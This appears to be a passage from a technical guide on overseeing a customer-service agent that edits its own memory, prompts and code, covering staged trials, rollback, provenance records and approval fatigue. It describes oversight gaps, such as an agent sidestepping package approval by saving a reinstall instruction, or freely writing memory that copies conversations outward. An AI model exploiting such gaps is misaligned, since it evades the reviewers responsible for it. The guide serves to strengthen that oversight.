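| 2 | 300 trial prompt edits without a serious error, and no compliance with 300 harmful requests | 5% | 2 weeks, plus 1 | Two batches in a row with at least 95 of 1,000 conversations reopened |
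| 3 | 300 trial patches without a serious error | 2% | 3 weeks, plus 1 | One refund that skips a required check, or two batches in a row with at least 60 of 600 reopened |
| 4 | 300 trial patches without a serious error, and more than 107 reopened conversations a week caused by control code | 1% | 6 weeks, plus 1 | One disclosure, one attempt to write to a closed file, or one batch with at least 60 of 600 reopened |

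The agent makes trial edits in a sandbox, working from stored failures. Edits that pass go to a trial group of customers before everyone else. Each kind of edit has its own group, so a bad result can be traced to one kind of edit. Narrowing what the agent may change moves it back one stage. An agent at stage 1 moves to writing drafts that a person must approve.

### The calculations behind the thresholds

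Even if 300 trial edits contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1%. If the agent adopts 20 memory entries a week, a 1% rate would mean about ten seriously wrong entries a year, so the later checks matter.

A typical memory entry affects only 2% of conversations, so even a terrible one would barely change the overall rate of reopened conversations. The shop therefore judges each entry by the conversations that loaded it. To get ten such conversations in a week, it needs 10/0.02 = 500 conversations, or 5% of traffic. The shop withdraws an entry if customers reopen three or more of those ten. A harmless entry has a 4% chance of being withdrawn, while an entry that causes half of its conversations to be reopened has a 95% chance. If all 20 entries are harmless, four or more withdrawals would occur in fewer than 1% of weeks, so that many withdrawals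 in a week is a reasonable signal to narrow the agent's rights.

Once fully released, a prompt edit affects every conversation. If it raised the share of conversations that customers reopen from 8% to 11%, the 300 extra reopened conversations a week would cost $1,800, at $6 each. A two-week trial on 5% of traffic covers 1,000 conversations, of which customers would normally reopen about 80. A batch of edits is withdrawn if they reopen 95 or more. A harmless batch has about a 5% chance of reaching that threshold, and a batch that raises the rate to 11% has a 94% chance. Two harmless batches in a row would both be withdrawn only about once in 400 times.

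For typed patches, the main danger is excessive refunds. A 2% trial group has about 29 conversations a day. If a tenth of them end in a refund averaging $30, refunds normally total about $86 a day. The payment service limits the group's refunds to $200 a day, so even the worst patch can pay out at most $4,200 over the 21-day trial. Customers would normally reopen 48 (8%) of the trial's 600 conversations. A harmless batch has about a 5% chance of reaching 60 reopened conversations, compared with 94% for a batch that raises the reopening rate to 12%.

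At 1% of traffic, the code trial has 14 conversations a day, so one person can read them all in about an hour. The payment service halves the daily limit to $100, so the maximum payout over six weeks is again $4,200. But a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 55% chance of never occurring in the 600 trial conversations. After full release it would affect about ten customers a week, so monitoring has to continue.

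The shop may never need stage 4. Suppose an engineer who earns $80 an hour reviews two code patches a week and spends two hours on each, which costs $320. If the patches prevent half the failures they target, and each reopened conversation costs $6, they must target at least 320/(0.5 × 6) ≈ 107 reopened conversations a week to break even. The estimated number is 80, though a sample of 200 leaves a range of about 53 to 119. The shop should classify a full week's failures before deciding. If the number stays near 80, its engineers should repair the control code themselves.

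### How MOSS puts a code edit into service

Cai and colleagues describe the full deployment sequence for MOSS:

1. A regular scan finds weak answers in recent sessions, and users can flag others. By default, a batch closes when it has eight items.
2. A coding program diagnoses the failures, plans a fix and writes it. Separate review steps check the plan and the code.
3. MOSS builds the new version and runs it in temporary containers, where the agent attempts each failed task several times. These containers can't reach the live agent or its stored data.
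4. MOSS tells the user that a new version is ready and waits for consent. The user can read the plan, the code changes and the scores.
5. A supervising program outside the agent's container replaces the running version.
6. For up to 90 seconds, the supervisor runs four health checks every five seconds. Three successful rounds in a row make the change permanent. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in a separate record so that a faulty request can't name the wrong one.

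The health checks test only whether the new version is running, and a version can pass in about 15 seconds. They don't test whether its answers are right, so an agent that promptly promises every customer a refund would pass. The replay also covers only failed tasks, so the shop would need to add conversations that the old version handled well. In Cai and colleagues' case study, consent was automatic, so the study provides no evidence about how well users judge new versions.

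MOSS switches versions all at once because each installation is a single agent tied to one user's data. A shop with thousands of customers can run two versions side by side. It should assign customers rather than conversations to the trial, so that someone who returns gets the same version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation by Ponduru that fits this case. A change is tested by replay, in a sandbox and on a small share of live traffic, then reviewed independently before wider release, with criteria for rolling it back.

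### What deployed products ask people to approve

NanoClaw, software that runs AI agents in containers, requires an administrator's approval before an agent can install software packages or add an MCP server, a program that gives the agent new tools. The administrator receives a card with the agent's request and reason. The agent can't write to its own source code or container settings at all.

The same agent may freely rewrite its memory and standing instructions. These edits leave no record of approval, and the folder containing the files has no version history unless the operator adds one. Someone has to open the files to review the edits, and has to edit the text or find a backup to undo them.

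In NanoClaw, whether a person reviews an edit therefore depends more on the edit's form than on its effect. A request to install a package that formats dates triggers an approval card, but an instruction to copy every conversation to an outside address does not. Checking packages makes sense because they can contain any code, and an agent under an attacker's influence would try to gain new abilities. But the agent can also install a package in its temporary workspace without approval. That copy doesn't carry over to other sessions, though the agent could save an instruction to reinstall it each time. Approval also covers a package's name rather than an exact version, because NanoClaw doesn't accept version numbers in requests.

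OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, has moved from approval in advance to reversal afterward. In June 2026, OpenClaw's blog post *Skill Workshop* explained that every skill the agent wrote would begin as an inactive proposal, because a user can ignore one bad answer but a bad skill can affect all later work. By September, according to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, the system applied an approved update only if the live skill still matched the version the proposal was based on. It ran a security scan and saved recovery data before changing anything.

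According to its release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* had already made automatic learning the default for new installations, while existing users kept their settings. Under OpenClaw's current manual page, also titled *Skill Workshop*, changes take effect immediately. A background review starts after ten rounds of model use and, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, can make only one change. Users can undo that change with a button, or choose a "propose" mode that saves changes as drafts instead of applying them.

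This widened edit rights, but the release notes don't report how often earlier proposals had been faulty. Someone has to notice a change before it can be undone, and OpenClaw keeps only ten earlier versions of each skill. If an agent changes a skill every day, the last good version could disappear in under two weeks. Because a skill can include scripts, the automatic setting covers some code as well as text.

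Hermes Agent also lets its agent write skills freely by default. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes an optional gate that holds every change until the user approves it.

The shop can avoid NanoClaw's imbalance by choosing which edits to review based on their possible effects. Most memory entries can take effect after automatic checks, but a person should approve any entry about payments, identity checks or sending information elsewhere.

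### Records that connect a fault to an edit

For each edit, the shop should keep:

- the exact change, a digital fingerprint of it and the version it started from
- the model that proposed it, and everything the model read while doing so
- the failures it was meant to fix, and any tasks it was expected to harm
- every test result, and who approved it and when
- the conversations that ran with it, including which memory entries each one loaded
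- any later memory, skill or patch that used it as a source
- the messages, payments and other outside actions that followed from it

*HarnessX* requires part of this list in advance. Each proposed edit must come with a statement of the components it changes, its intended effect and the tasks it is expected to improve or harm. The gate checks that this statement is complete before running any tests, and it stores rejected edits with the reason for rejection. These records can later show whether the agent keeps proposing the same bad idea.

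A simple version history makes the records easier to use. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats agent improvement like ordinary software releases, with one official line of versions. With such a history, the shop can look up which version was running during any conversation.

The link from edits to outside actions is the one most often missing. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends that every outside action point back to the stored records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a specific list of things to fix. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any form of rollback.

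### Tracing and withdrawing one bad memory

Suppose the shop offers a $20 credit for late deliveries in March, and the agent saves "Offer a $20 credit if a delivery is late." The entry passes its trial because it is true at the time. The offer ends on a Sunday night, but the entry stays. The agent loads it in about 29 conversations a day, and by Wednesday night it has given 86 unauthorized credits worth $1,720. The credits add about $570 a day to ordinary refunds of about $4,300, so the total stays below the agent's overall refund limit of $6,000.

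An accountant notices credits dated after the offer ended. The log of loaded memories shows that all 86 conversations used the same entry, and the entry's record gives the date and the announcement it came from. The shop pauses all self-edits and withdraws the entry. The records show that the agent had used the entry to write two more memories and a prompt edit about mentioning credits early.

| What the bad entry led to | Does restoring the old memory file fix it? | What the shop must do |
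|---|---|---|
| The entry itself | Yes, if the shop kept a good version | Check that no copies remain |
| Two later memories | Only if the restored file is older than both | Withdraw them, then rebuild anything useful |
| The prompt edit | No | Restore the earlier prompt |
| Messages promising credits | No | Contact the customers |
| $1,720 in credits | No | Honor or cancel them |
| Any private information sent | No | Tell those affected and limit further harm |

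Because the entry caused wrong payments, the agent can now only draft memory entries. The shop can restore its earlier rights once the gate requires an expiry date on every entry about an offer and rejects a new set of test entries that lack one.

### Why restoring a version is not enough

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever reverses the change must have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The credits don't meet the third condition, no matter how good the backups are.

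Restoring everything can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested files that somebody else had changed after an agent's edit, and found that putting back the old copy erased the later changes. Merging the versions kept changes to separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. If the shop restored Sunday's memory file, it would also delete every correct entry added since then, so it should withdraw only the bad entry and whatever came from it.

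Some recovery tools undo less than users might expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind command doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents) or most changes made outside the session. Claude Code also deletes old snapshots, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one. A deployer can discover such gaps by installing a known bad edit in a sandbox and trying to remove it. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tests both the gate and the rollback of robot skills with deliberately inserted faults.

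An agent restored to an earlier state may also repeat an action, such as a payment, because its memory no longer includes having done it. The payment service should therefore keep its own record and refuse duplicates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recent recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services. One of them, Planarian, runs prepared compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking, but this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

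Memories derived from a bad entry are harder to find than the entry itself. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced. The paper's own method first withdraws everything that depends on the source, then rebuilds what it can from valid material. This left no affected items in use, but that result follows from the design and assumes a complete record of which items were derived from which. After deletions, the method restored only 22.4% of the items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other.

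Withdrawal can also remove far too much if each memory draws on many sources. If a memory has *f* sources and the deployer withdraws a random share *p* of all sources, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. In one *Forget the Lineage* (2026) experiment, withdrawing 1% of conversation turns removed 74.8% of derived memories. In two of the conversations, writing each memory from only four consecutive turns, without consulting older memories, reduced the loss from 64.4% to 3.9%. The shop's agent should therefore write memories from a few identified messages rather than summaries of summaries.

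### Retesting after a change of model

A new base model changes the agent even if nobody edits the harness. Cai and colleagues point out that fixes made in text become more or less effective as the model changes. The shop should return the agent to writing drafts and compare three combinations on the same 1,000 stored conversations: the old model with the current harness, the new model with the current harness, and the new model with the original harness. If the new model does as well with the original harness as with the current one, it may no longer need many of the agent's edits. Wei and colleagues recommend similar comparisons, including one with a harness developed from scratch for the new model.

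The shop should also repeat the harmful requests and the tests with planted instructions. If the new model will write edits, it needs its own 300 trial edits for each stage. If it also scores conversations or helps the gate, staff must compare its judgments with their own on a fresh sample, because a change in scores could come from the scorer. Proofs about unchanged code still hold, but the new model may respond differently to a tool's error message, so the behavior around that code needs testing.

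Every saved version of the harness should record which model it used. Restoring last month's harness with this month's model creates a combination that nobody has tested, and the old model may no longer be available.

### Signs of a failing stage or unread approvals

A stage may be failing even if each batch passes. One sign is that the agent keeps editing the same item or reverses its own earlier changes, as Jiang and colleagues' agent did with its retrieval limit. Other signs are that the memory file grows but reopened conversations don't fall, more conversations are transferred to staff, or refunds rise along with customer ratings. The shop can keep 1% of customers on the original harness to help it detect a slow decline, unless a known fault makes that unsafe.

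Too many approval requests encourage people to approve without reading. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that their safeguard would have triggered about 1.57 requests per run. At that rate, 10,000 conversations a week would produce 15,700 requests, which would take 131 hours to review at 30 seconds each. The shop should require approval only for edits and for the few actions with serious consequences.

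Batch approval has a similar problem. In the same study, one reviewer approved 139 AI-suggested tool ratings in batches. The suggestions included errors, such as rating a browser tool read-only when it could write to a file. Hermes Agent lets users approve all waiting skill changes with one command, and in chat apps it shortens the comparison of old and new text, so a user can approve text that never appeared on the screen.

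Approval times give a quick check on whether reviewers are reading the edits. Someone who reads 200 words a minute needs two minutes for a 400-word edit, so a typical approval time of ten seconds means that nobody is reading. Approval rates near 100% are less conclusive, because the gate may already have removed the bad edits. A better test is to mix known bad edits into the queue while blocking them from taking effect. If a reviewer catches 29 in a row, the shop can have 95% confidence that the reviewer catches at least 90% of similar edits. If reviewers miss several, the shop should narrow the agent's rights until there are fewer edits to review or more people to review them.
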